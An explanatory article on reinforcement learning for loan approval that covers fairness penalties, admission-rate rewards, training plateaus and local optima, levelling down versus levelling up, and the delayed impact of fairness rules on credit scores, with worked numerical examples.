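# Fairness disparities and profit as joint rewards in reinforcement learning: poor local optima and the trade-off between accuracy and equity

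## Lending as a sequence of decisions, and what the learner is rewarded for

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for their results. For an agent that approves loans, the reward is usually the lender's profit. Researchers concerned with how such an agent treats different groups of applicants have added terms to that reward, such as a penalty when one group is approved more often than another or a bonus when the lender approves many people overall. Each added term may reduce profit, but it may also help the agent get out of a poor policy where training on profit alone would have stalled.

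Research on fairness in reinforcement learning is about ten years old. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) opened the subject in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* with the example of a firm whose hiring choices change who applies later. In a survey of the same title, Reuel and Ma (2024) note that a reward normally tracks one objective, and that maximising it need not involve fairness to groups. Lending has become an established test bed, which *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) attributes partly to US rules on credit scoring and banking.

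### The decision process

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state $s_t$ (the applicant's credit score and group, say) and takes an action $a_t$, here approve or reject. It then receives a reward $r_t$, the change in the lender's cash. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for turning states into actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

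$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later money counts.

Lending is a sequence of decisions because a loan changes the borrower. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues simulated borrowers with scores between 300 and 850, adding 75 points for a repaid loan and subtracting 150 for a default. In a similar model in Jabbari and Wang's *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026), a rejected applicant's score stays the same. Real scores are more complicated, though *Important Announcements*, from the American student-loan servicer MOHELA, put payment history first among more than 25 factors.

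On Liu's figures, a loan to an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying raises that person's score by an average of 0.75 × 75 − 0.25 × 150 = 18.75 points. The loan can still lose the lender money. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) considers a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, which makes a default 82/18 times as costly as a missed good customer. If that lender earns 18 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 82 on a default, it loses 7 dollars on average by lending to this applicant. Jabbari and Wang use the term "investment candidates" for people whose scores improve on average with a loan that loses the lender money.

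A lender that considers only the immediate loan turns them all away. But if a borrower who has had one loan brings in 12 dollars on the next (a generous assumption that keeps the arithmetic short), approval can be profitable. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two loans together are worth −7 + 0.9 × 12 = 3.8 dollars, but with $\gamma = 0.5$ they are worth −1 dollar, so the lender would still reject the borrower.

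### Rates, and what counts as equal

The admission rate is the share of applicants whom the lender approves. The default rate is the share of approved borrowers who fail to repay, and the true positive rate is the share approved among applicants who would repay. The table applies these rates to two invented groups, with Liu's score changes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
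| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Approved | 60 | 40 |
| Approved and repaid | 56 | 35 |
| Approved and defaulted | 4 | 5 |
| Admission rate | 60% | 40% |
| Default rate | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% |
| Mean score before | 650 | 600 |
| Mean score after | 686 | 618.75 |

Write $D = 1$ for approval, $Y = 1$ for an applicant who would repay, and $G$ for the group. Demographic parity demands equal admission rates:

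$$P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B).$$

This lender misses it by 20 percentage points. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced, demands equal true positive rates:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=B).$$

The same lender meets it exactly, though a real lender couldn't check this without knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid. Equality of outcome instead concerns the results of lending decisions. Jabbari and Wang require that the groups' mean scores after lending, $\mu'_A$ and $\mu'_B$, differ by no more than a tolerance $\alpha$, so that $|\mu'_A - \mu'_B| \le \alpha$. Here the gap has grown from 50 points to 67.25. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a stricter version that requires equal distributions of features in the long run, since two groups can have the same mean but different distributions.

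The fairness definitions conflict. If the lender approves 20 more people in group B, half of whom repay, admission rates become equal at 60%, but the true positive rates are 90% and 70%, and group B's average score gain falls from 18.75 points to 11.25. This is a small example of the harm from equal admission rates that the early lending studies examined.

### Constraint, penalty, multiplier

The lender in the table earns 91 × 18 − 9 × 82 = 900 dollars, but with equal admission rates it would earn 101 × 18 − 19 × 82 = 260 dollars. There are several ways to make an agent choose equal rates despite the lower profit.

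A hard constraint excludes unfair policies by having the agent maximise $\eta(\pi)$ subject to $b(\pi) \le \delta$, where $b$ is the disparity and $\delta$ the tolerance. *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) applies this to a simulated bank with a tolerance of 0.1. The constrained policy had an equal-opportunity gap of 0.10, compared with 0.37 for a policy that did not use race. Enforcing demographic parity cost the bank more than enforcing equal opportunity. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) imposes the limit at every time step, which is harder to satisfy than a limit on the average.

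A fairness penalty puts a price on disparity instead. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, maximise

$$J(\pi) = \eta(\pi) - \alpha\, b(\pi)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ (no relation to the tolerance above) is the penalty weight, in effect an exchange rate between dollars and disparity. Squaring matters more than it might seem to. Closing the 20-point gap cost our lender 640 dollars, or 3,200 per unit of gap if the cost is even along the way. A penalty on the plain gap closes it entirely once the weight exceeds 3,200. A squared penalty weakens as the gap shrinks, so the agent stops at a gap of 3,200/(2α): with a weight of 16,000, ten points of disparity remain.

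Nobody knows the right weight in advance, and the third method adjusts it during training. The weight becomes a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ in the objective $\eta(\pi) - \lambda\,(b(\pi) - \delta)$, and after each round of training

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \kappa\,(b(\pi) - \delta)\right),$$

with $\kappa$ a step size. While the disparity exceeds the tolerance, the price rises; below the tolerance it falls. The trouble is the lag. When the disparity first reaches the tolerance, $\lambda$ still stands at the height it accumulated on the way, and it goes on pushing. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the oscillation and overshoot of such training to this accumulation, and damp it with terms that react to the current violation and its rate of change. The cure is partial: Zhang, Zhang and colleagues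 (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still find oscillations and frequent violations with the damped version, and report up to 74% fewer violations with their own.

A rate reward differs from a disparity penalty, though the two are often terms in the same sum. *MAFE* (2025), a set of simulated institutions that includes a loan pipeline, distinguishes direct rewards such as profit from rate-based ones such as the share of a population that holds insurance. A lender's version would reward the agent for a high overall admission rate or a low overall default rate, without regard to group. Our first lender approves 100 of 200 applicants. If 80 of those 100 came from group A and 20 from group B, its admission-rate reward would be the same, but its parity penalty would triple. A lender that approves nobody has no disparity in admissions, so its penalty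 is zero, but it also has the lowest possible admission rate.

### Where policy search gets stuck

An agent that approves nobody may also never learn to do otherwise. Most agents in this literature learn by policy gradient, which repeatedly estimates what small change to the policy's parameters would raise the return and makes that change. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice, also limits how far the policy can move in one update. These methods can therefore settle on a local optimum near where they start, even when a better policy exists.

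Go back to the investment candidates. Suppose the lender approves each of them with probability $q$ in both of two rounds, without discounting. A first loan loses 7 dollars whenever it comes, and a second earns 12. The expected return per person is

$$-7q + q\,[\,12q - 7(1-q)\,] = 19q^2 - 14q.$$

At $q = 1$ this gives a profit of 5 dollars, and at $q = 0$ it gives none. Small increases from $q = 0$ reduce the return, because a lender that seldom approves applicants still loses money on first loans but rarely gets to make the second. The return falls to about −2.6 dollars near $q = 0.37$ before rising again. So $q = 0$ is a local optimum, because no small change improves it, though a better policy exists. Some papers call this a local minimum because their software minimises a loss, usually the negative of the return.

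Ahmed and colleagues, in *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018), found a valley of poor policies between two solutions in a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. They could calculate the gradient exactly in this grid, so noisy estimates did not cause the valley. Adding a bonus for randomness in the policy (entropy) connected the two solutions along the line they examined.

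On a plateau, the policy can still improve, but the gradient of its expected reward is close to zero. Suppose the agent approves a loan with probability $q$ and adjusts $q$ through the standard logistic function. The slope of its expected profit is then $q(1-q)$ times the profit per loan. This factor is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ but only about 0.001 at $q = 0.001$, so a lender that has nearly stopped lending learns about 250 times more slowly, even if its applicants are excellent. Agarwal and colleagues describe the extreme case in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), where a policy that never reaches a rewarding state has a gradient of exactly zero, however bad the policy is.

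A saddle point is flat too, but the surface around it rises in some directions and falls in others. In *Ray Interference* (2019), Schaul and colleagues analysed an agent with two objectives, each scored from 0 to 1, and found saddle points, with plateaus nearby, where the agent has mastered one objective and not begun the other. In their equations, when the first objective is at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, the second improves at a rate of 0.0081, compared with 0.1025 once it has reached 0.5. An agent rewarded for both profit and fairness may therefore learn to make money and then appear to learn nothing else for a long time. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (2019) offers a general explanation of why reshaping a reward can help, which is that it improves the curvature around saddle points.

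Experimenters rarely establish which of these they have encountered. A flat learning curve is consistent with all of them, and "stuck in a local optimum" often means only that the curve has flattened.

### What "accuracy" means

The trade-off is commonly called accuracy against equity, where "accuracy" can mean the share of correct decisions, the profit, or the agent's total reward. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) separates two of these. Its accuracy cost counts both bad loans and good customers turned away, while its selective cost counts only the outcomes of approved applicants, as a lender's books do.

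The two lenders from the table and its variant show that accuracy, profit and total reward can rank lenders differently. The original lender decides correctly in 152 of 200 cases, by approving people who repay and rejecting people who would not. The lender with equal admission rates also gets 152 right, because its 20 extra approvals go to ten people who repay and ten who do not. Both are therefore 76% accurate, but the original lender makes a profit of 900 dollars and the other makes 260. If the reward is profit minus a penalty of 4,000 dollars times the admission gap, the original lender's total falls to 100 and the other's stays at 260, so the less profitable lender is the better agent under this reward.

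Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender's accuracy-based loss can improve after deployment because borrowers have become less creditworthy. People whose scores have collapsed are easy to reject correctly. Rising accuracy in a lending simulation may therefore reflect borrowers' declining creditworthiness.

### Rates per step and rates per episode

One choice remains, and it is easy to overlook in a formula. An episode, one run of the simulation from start to finish, contains many steps, and a designer can compare the groups' rates at each step or add everything up first. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the two methods disagree almost completely:

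| | Blue group | Red group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0 of 1 approved | 0 of 100 approved | 0 |
| Second step | 100 of 100 approved | 1 of 1 approved | 0 |
| Whole episode | 100 of 101 approved | 1 of 101 approved | 99/101, about 0.98 |

The lender shows no gap in approval rates at any step, yet over the episode it approves nearly everyone in one group and almost no one in the other. Averaging the step-wise gaps hides this disparity because one red approval changes the red group's approval rate by 0.01 at the first step and by 1 at the second. If the single red approval moved to the first step, the step-wise gaps would become 0.01 and 1, though the red group would still have one loan. A step-wise penalty therefore gives the agent an incentive to approve applicants at some steps rather than others, which Xu and colleagues call temporal discrimination.

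Their remedy is the long-term benefit rate, a group's total approvals divided by its total applications (or, for equal opportunity, by its total of applicants who would repay). *MAFE* divides totals in the same way, for its rate rewards as well as its penalties. The price is mathematical. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a return that is a sum of rewards, one per step, and a ratio of two sums is not that. Xu and colleagues get round it with the quotient rule. If $S$ and $D$ are a group's expected totals of approvals and applications, then

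$$\nabla \frac{S}{D} = \frac{\nabla S}{D} - \frac{S\,\nabla D}{D^2},$$

and since $S$ and $D$ are each plain sums, PPO can estimate both gradients in the usual way.

Whole-episode rates can hide unequal treatment within the episode. A lender could refuse the red group for years and then balance the totals with loans at the end, which would do little for someone who needed a loan in the first year. Using these rates also requires memory. In the lending simulation of *Remembering to Be Fair*, fairness depends on how many loans each group has received so far, so an agent that observes only the current applicants cannot determine which group has received fewer.

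## A worked example: two groups, one lender and four reward terms

The example in this section is an illustration. Its numbers are made up and small enough to check by hand.

A lender earns 0.3 on each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default. Good applicants repay with probability 0.95, so a loan to one of them is worth 0.95 × 0.3 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.235 on average. Weak applicants repay with probability 0.45, so a loan to one of them is worth 0.45 × 0.3 − 0.55 × 1 = −0.415 on average. Two groups of equal size apply for loans. Group A has 60% good applicants and group B has 40%.

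The agent's reward per applicant can contain four terms:

$$R = P + u\,m - w\,|m_A - m_B| - v\,d.$$

Here $P$ is profit, $m$ is the overall admission rate, $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two groups' admission rates, and $d$ is the default rate. The weights are $u$ for the admission reward, $w$ for the fairness penalty and $v$ for the default rate. The loan simulation in *MAFE* adds up the same kinds of terms. With all three weights at zero, the best policy approves every good applicant and nobody else. It earns 0.5 × 0.235 = 0.1175 per applicant and leaves a 20-point gap between the groups' admission rates.

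### Before the agent can tell applicants apart

An untrained agent can't distinguish good applicants from weak ones, so it approves everyone with the same probability $q$. Since half of all applicants are weak, an approval earns 0.5 × 0.235 − 0.5 × 0.415 = −0.09 on average. Training therefore pushes $q$ towards zero before the agent learns whom to lend to.

The fall slows down because of the factor $q(1-q)$ from the previous section. If the agent starts at $q$ = 50% and follows the exact gradient with a step size of 1, $q$ reaches 10% after about 150 updates, 1% after about 1,200 and 0.1% after about 11,000.

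Recovery is just as slow. If the agent's approval probability has fallen to 1% by the time it can recognise good applicants, it needs about 920 updates to bring their approval probability back to 50%, and only about 110 more to reach 90%. From 0.1%, the climb to 50% takes about 8,600. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) describe this condition as saturation on a poor action and trace it to bad starting points or to sudden changes in the environment after training has settled. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) contains a proof that gradient ascent can stay in a poor region for a number of steps proportional to the number of available actions. That bound matters little for a lender with two actions, whose delay comes from how low $q$ has fallen.

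These counts assume exact averages, but a real agent has only samples. A thousand applicants yield about ten loans at $q$ = 1% and about one at 0.1%, and the agent can learn little about credit scoring from one loan. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) uses "censoring" for the end state, in which a system keeps refusing some kind of applicant, so those people never enter its training data and retraining doesn't correct the refusal. The fairness penalty doesn't help either, because almost no gap is left to penalise.

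This is a plateau of early training and not a strict local optimum. At any $q$, approving slightly more good applicants and no more weak ones would raise profit, and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that training with exact gradients does reach the best policy under certain conditions, given enough time. Whether the collapse happens at all depends on how clearly the agent's inputs separate the two kinds of applicant. Let the log-odds of approval be $b + kx$, where the input $x$ equals $s$ for good applicants and $-s$ for weak ones, and $k$ starts at zero. The first update then changes a good applicant's log-odds in proportion to

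$$-0.09 + 0.325\,s^2.$$

This is positive when $s = 1$, and approvals of good applicants rise from the start, but when $s = 0.2$ it is −0.077, and the agent begins by refusing both good and weak applicants.

An admission reward adds $u$ to the value of every approval. Any $u$ above 0.09 makes indiscriminate lending worth more than no lending, which pushes the agent toward lending instead of away from it. But $u$ should stay below 0.415, or approving weak applicants becomes worthwhile too. At $u = 0.2$ an indiscriminate approval is worth 0.11, a good applicant 0.435 and a weak one −0.215. The agent may well overshoot and approve nearly everyone for a while, and it will be slow to correct this too, because $q(1-q)$ is as small near one as near zero, but in the meantime it will be making loans and observing who repays.

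An agent may also learn to use group membership before credit quality, since the group is often the simpler input. An indiscriminate approval loses 0.025 in A and 0.155 in B. An admission reward of $u = 0.1$ would then push approvals up in A and down in B. Without a fairness penalty, the designer would need $u$ above 0.155 to push both up.

*Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas and colleagues, 2022) simulates a lender with a similar problem. A repaid loan earned 0.2, a default lost 0.8 and about 27% of applicants defaulted, so random lending lost about 0.07 per loan. The agents could not stop lending, because they had to approve one or ten of every hundred applicants in each round. All three types of agent made money when repayment followed the kind of statistical model they used, but none did when a neural network generated the repayments.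 Compulsory lending continued to supply data, but the agents' model was too simple to fit them, and an admission reward would have the same limitation.

Agents that reject everyone also appear in published experiments. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues ran seven algorithms on simulated bail decisions, and two of them achieved zero disparity by granting bail to nobody. One of the two, a constrained method called FOCOPS, finished with the 1,000 units of reward it had started with, and none of the other six finished higher. The researchers attribute the result to the large penalty for a wrong release, and refusing everyone may have been the best policy for that reward. In that case the fault lay in the reward, and no change to the training would have helped. For each algorithm, the researchers chose the settings with the highest reward among those with a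 disparity below 0.05. This rule could not have screened out an agent that refuses everyone, because such an agent always meets that limit.

### One group at a time

Now suppose the agent recognises good applicants perfectly but starts by rejecting everyone. The penalty weight is $w = 0.15$ and there is no admission reward. Group A is half of all applicants, so each unit of A's admission rate adds 0.235/2 = 0.1175 in profit, but it also adds a unit of gap, which subtracts 0.15 from the reward. Approving all the good applicants in A, 60% of the group, therefore changes the reward by 0.6 × (0.1175 − 0.15) = −0.0195. The same arithmetic holds for B. The table shows how the reward changes when the lender admits the best 10% of one group or of both.

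| | B stays at 0% | B moves to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A stays at 0% | 0 | −0.00325 |
| A moves to 10% | −0.00325 | +0.0235 |

A learner that changes one group's admission rate at a time never leaves the top left corner, where it rejects everyone, even though raising both rates together would immediately increase the reward. Strictly speaking, then, rejecting everyone is not a local optimum here either. Plotted against the two admission rates, the reward has a single peak, with a sharp ridge leading up to it along the line of equal rates. On the ridge, raising only one group's rate lowers the reward, so the learner has to raise both together.

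An ordinary policy-gradient agent that updates both groups together can do this. Whenever A is slightly ahead, the gradient pushes A down at 0.0325 and B up at 0.2675, so the two groups' rates zigzag upwards. The agents at risk are those that have separate parts for each group, such as two branches trained in turn, and those that have learned to recognise good applicants in only one group.

Two branches that share a reward are playing a game in the game-theoretic sense. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that one can treat such a game as a single decision over joint actions if a central planner makes it, but not if the players learn independently. He adds that noisy independent learners tend to settle on the "risk-dominant" outcome, the safer choice for a player unsure of what the other will do. In the table, that outcome is lending. Branch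 A gains on average by moving to 10% as long as branch B moves with a probability above 0.0325/0.3, or about 11%. A moderate amount of random exploration in both branches would therefore probably be enough to escape this trap.

An admission reward of 0.2 removes it. The gain per unit of one group's admission rate rises to (0.235 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2175, which exceeds the penalty of 0.15. Any $u$ above 0.065 would be enough. The agent can now raise A alone to 60%, for a reward of 0.0405. Raising B to 40% then increases the reward to 0.1875, and raising B to 60% increases it to 0.196.

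Squaring the gap in the penalty also works. The squared penalty has zero slope when the gap is zero, so the first few approvals in either group always increase the reward, and the lender then has a reason to approve more applicants in the other group. However, as the previous section showed, a squared penalty tends to leave some of the gap in place.

### Levelling down and levelling up

In that last step, from 40% to 60%, the lender approves weak applicants in B in order to match A. It could have matched the groups more cheaply by turning away good applicants in A. Here are the two ways of closing the gap beside the policy that ignores it:

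| Policy | Admission rates, A and B | Profit | Reward with $w$ = 0.15 | Reward with $w$ = 0.15 and $u$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only the good | 60%, 40% | 0.1175 | 0.0875 | 0.1875 |
| Level down | 40%, 40% | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.174 |
| Level up | 60%, 60% | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.196 |

With the penalty alone, levelling down is the best policy, because refusing a third of A's good applicants costs the lender 0.0235 per applicant overall, while approving a third of B's weak ones costs 0.0415. Levelling down benefits nobody in B. Adding an admission reward of 0.2 makes levelling up the best policy. Potential-based shaping rewards provably cannot change which policy is best in this way.

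Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is the normal result of the usual fairness methods. Demographic parity requires a system to approve the same percentage of each group, but that percentage can be anything from 0% to 100%. A method that maximises accuracy under this rule therefore reverses the decisions that can be changed with the least loss of accuracy. These are the ones the system is least confident about, and both groups have some, so the method reverses decisions in each. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples of two popular fairness toolkits, one of them on German credit data, and in both the better-off group lost ground as the worse-off group gained. Standard reports don't show this because they give only the difference between the groups' rates, not the rates themselves. In the table,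 the two policies that close the gap both have a disparity of zero, but they differ by 20 points in how many people get a loan.

Something similar has happened outside simulations. A legal settlement required Meta to reduce differences in which groups of people see certain ads, and *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports tests of the resulting system with real ads. The differences shrank on the settlement's measure, but that measure did not require the total number of people who saw the ads to stay the same. Advertisers' costs rose, and as a result fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

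One remedy is to hold the total steady. In simulated ad delivery, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that a fairness constraint alone could leave some users worse off and none better off. Requiring the platform to show as many of the important ads as before prevented this and shifted the burden from users to the platform. The equivalent rule for our lender fixes the overall approval rate at 50% and approves half of each group. Profit is then 0.085, so the lender gives up 0.0325, though group A's approval rate still falls from 60% to 50%.

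Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer minimum rates. A floor of 60% for each group would force our lender to level up. A softer version rewards the agent for the lower of the two groups' admission rates. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that for lenders of this general kind, putting more weight on the worst-off group never lowers either group's admission rate, but putting more weight on the gap can lower the better-off group's rate. If we replace the example's penalty and admission reward with a reward of 0.25 times the lower admission rate, levelling up scores 0.226, approving only the good scores 0.2175 and levelling down scores 0.194. The ridge at zero also disappears, because raising one group's rate alone is no longer penalised.

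An admission reward is less targeted, and increasing it does not have a steady effect. With $w$ = 0.15, the lender levels down when $u$ is below 0.065. Between 0.065 and 0.115, it does best by approving only the good applicants, which brings back the 20-point gap. It levels up only when $u$ is above 0.115. A designer who tried a small admission reward first would see disparity get worse and might well abandon the idea.

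### The default rate pulls the other way

Levelling up closes the gap in admission rates but opens a gap of almost 17 points in default rates. Out of 100 applicants in B, the lender now approves 40 good ones, of whom 2 default, and 20 weak ones, of whom 11 default. B's default rate is therefore 13/60, or 21.7%, while A's remains at 5%.

Levelling up may not benefit borrowers. With the score changes from the previous section (75 points up for a repaid loan, 150 down for a default), a weak applicant who gets a loan loses an average of 48.75 points. Levelling up therefore lowers B's average gain from 25.5 points to 15.75, while A's is 38.25. Levelling down would have given both groups 25.5. "Up" and "down" refer to admission rates, and in this example the policy that sounds better leaves B with the smaller average gain.

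A designer who worries about this might add the fourth term, a penalty on the overall default rate. Levelling up has a default rate of 16/120, or 13.3%, while the other two policies have 5%. Its reward is only 0.0085 higher than the next best (0.196 against 0.1875), so a weight $v$ above 0.0085/0.0833, or about 0.10, removes its lead. The policy that approves only the good applicants then has the highest reward of the three, and the original gap returns.

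Just below that weight, the default term creates a local optimum, the first in this example. At $v$ = 0.095, approving only good borrowers scores 0.18275. Raising B's admission rate from 40% to 45% lowers the score to 0.1826, but raising it to 60% increases the score to 0.1833. The score falls before it rises because the first weak borrowers admitted increase the default rate, initially 5%, more than later ones do. For any $v$ between 0.085 and 0.10, an agent that improves its policy in small steps would stop at 40%, although a better policy exists at 60%.

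Earlier in training, the same term can be useful. The default rate depends on the mix of approved borrowers, not their number, so its gradient doesn't fade as approvals become rare. For an agent stuck at $q$ = 1% that can tell applicants apart, a weight of 0.1 on the default rate pushes approvals of good applicants up about ten times as hard as profit does, and pushes approvals of weak ones down. This assumes exact averages. In practice, the agent would have to estimate the default rate from a handful of loans, and if it made no loans, the rate would be undefined. Software that sets an undefined rate to zero gives a perfect score to a lender that rejects everyone.

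### The window for each weight

Levelling up beats approving only the good applicants when

$$u + 2w > 0.415 + 0.83\,v.$$

Raising the admission reward or the fairness penalty makes this condition easier to meet, and raising the default-rate term makes it harder. For example, if the designer raises $v$ to 0.2, $u$ has to rise above about 0.28 to keep the groups level at 60%. Each weight also has an upper limit, set by a different problem in each case. The table starts from $u$ = 0.2, $w$ = 0.15 and $v$ = 0, and gives the range for each weight with the other two held fixed.

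| Weight | Range in which it helps | Below the range | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission reward $u$ | 0.115 to 0.415 | The lender levels down or keeps the gap | Weak applicants in both groups become worth approving |
| Fairness penalty $w$ | 0.1075 to 0.2175 | The gap of 20 points remains | A learner that changes one group at a time stays at rejecting everyone |
| Default-rate weight $v$ | 0 to 0.10 (0.085 for small steps) | (no lower limit) | The lender drops the weak applicants in B and the gap returns |

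The limits are easy to find here because every number is known. A real designer has to estimate those numbers, and the ranges between the limits are narrow compared with the likely errors in the estimates. If weak applicants repaid with probability 0.35 instead of 0.45, each loan to them would lose 0.545, and the lower limit for $u$ would rise from 0.115 to 0.245. An admission reward of 0.2 would then be too small, and the lender would go back to approving only the good applicants, leaving the 20-point gap.

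## Early lending studies: equal rates today and wider gaps later

The first studies of fair lending estimated repayment probabilities from real credit scores. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* used 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003 and each person's race. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the next 18 to 24 months. Hardt, Price and Srebro calculated how much a lender that breaks even at an 82% repayment rate would earn under each of five rules.

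| Rule | How the lender sets its thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% repay | 100% |
| Single threshold | One score for everyone, at which 82% repay overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | By group, so that true positive rates match | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | By group and partly at random, so that approval rates match among people who repay and also among people who default | 80.2% |
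| Demographic parity | By group, so that admission rates match | 69.8% |

The single threshold is a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. It costs the lender almost nothing, but among applicants who would not default, black applicants qualify much less often than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reverses that difference. For each racial group, the equal-opportunity threshold lies between the profit-maximising and demographic-parity thresholds.

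Equal opportunity costs 7.2% of profit, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity, and its cost would shrink as the lender's predictions improved. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would approve exactly the people who repay, which satisfies equal opportunity at no cost. Demographic parity would still force that lender to refuse good applicants in one group or approve bad ones in another. Equalised odds is expensive because the scores predict repayment better for white applicants than for minorities, and the rule doesn't let the lender use the extra accuracy.

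These percentages don't represent the cost to a real bank. An 18% chance of default on any account corresponds to only about a 2% chance on a new loan. The researchers chose the broader measure because it made the differences between the rules easier to see.

In the United States, lenders generally may not set thresholds by race or sex, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating on those and other listed grounds (Mayer Brown, 2026). The act's regulations allow special purpose credit programs, which can reserve loans for an underserved group, but a final rule of April 22, 2026 bars creditors from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define that group, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page *12 CFR Part 1002*. Mayer Brown, a law firm, reports that the new limits apply to for-profit lenders and have an effective date of July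 21, 2026, and that the rule has been challenged in court.

### How an equal admission rate can lower a group's scores

Hardt, Price and Srebro counted the profit from one round of loans and left the borrowers' scores unchanged. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* added the next step, in which loans change scores. The average score in group $j$ changes by

$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x),$$

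where $\pi_j(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$, $\tau_j(x)$ is the probability that the lender approves them, and $\Delta(x)$ is the average change in score for a borrower who starts at $x$. Refused applicants add nothing to the sum. A positive total is improvement, zero is stagnation and a negative total is decline, which Liu and colleagues also call active harm. They use "relative harm" for a result below what the group would have had from a lender that simply maximised profit.

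A borrower gains 75 points for repaying a loan and loses 150 for defaulting. One who repays with probability $\rho$ gains $225\rho - 150$ points on average, so the loan helps on average only if $\rho$ is above two thirds. The table applies this to an invented group of 100 applicants, with the lender approving the safest first.

| Applicants | Repayment probability | Average change per loan | Change in the group's mean if the lender stops here |
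|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| Next 20 | 75% | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| Next 30 | 60% | −15 | +9.75 |
| Last 30 | 40% | −60 | −8.25 |

A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. It approves only the first 20 applicants, and the group gains 10.5 points. The group would do best at an admission rate of 40%, and up to 65% it does at least as well as under profit maximisation. Between 65% and about 86%, its mean score still rises, but by less than under profit maximisation. Above that, the mean score falls. Liu and colleagues call this relation between the admission rate and the change in mean score the outcome curve. They prove that if applicants with higher scores gain more from a loan, the curve always rises to a single peak (or plateau) and then falls.

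The profit-maximising lender stays on the safe side of the curve because it requires a higher repayment probability than borrowers need to benefit on average. A bank loses the principal on a default but earns only the interest on a repaid loan, so its break-even point, 80% here, is above the borrower's 67%. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is higher, and prove that profit maximisation then never lowers a group's average score. It can still miss possible gains, such as those from lending to the 20 applicants who repay with probability 75%.

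Demographic parity removes this protection, because the lender's admission rate in one group now depends on the other. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the groups' shares of all applicants, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ the expected profit on the last loan that the lender approves in each. At the most profitable equal rate,

$$g_A\,u_A + g_B\,u_B = 0,$$

apart from small jumps where many applicants share a score. If B is 18% of applicants, the lender will accept a loss of about 4.6 dollars on the last loan in B for each dollar it earns on the last loan in A. A small group is cheap to over-lend to, so the lender raises B's rate almost to the level it would have chosen for A.

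Group size also explains why the lender in the worked example behaved differently. Its two groups were equally large, and with a fairness penalty alone it levelled down. If group B had been 18% of its applicants, levelling up would have cost 0.015 per applicant and levelling down 0.039. The lender would therefore have levelled up, with the same losses to the weak applicants' scores.

Equal opportunity can cause over-lending in the same way, but it can also give the protected group fewer loans than profit maximisation would. Demographic parity never does this when the group starts with the lower approval rate. Suppose 30% of applicants in the protected group B are certain to repay and the rest are certain to default, while in group A half repay with probability 85% and half with probability 75%. The profit-maximising lender approves 30% of B and 50% of A. This includes everyone in B who would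 repay, but only 53% of those in A who would. If B is 18% of applicants, the most profitable way to equalise the approval rates among those who would repay is to turn away good applicants in B. Liu and colleagues found that neither rule is better in general, because each can do harm where the other helps.

They tested the theory on the TransUnion scores, where 18% of borrowers were black and 82% were white. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score. Equal opportunity changed it by about as much as profit maximisation did, and neither caused a decline. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the rules lowered the group's average. The higher cost made the lender stricter with white applicants, so it needed to make fewer loans to black applicants to match them.

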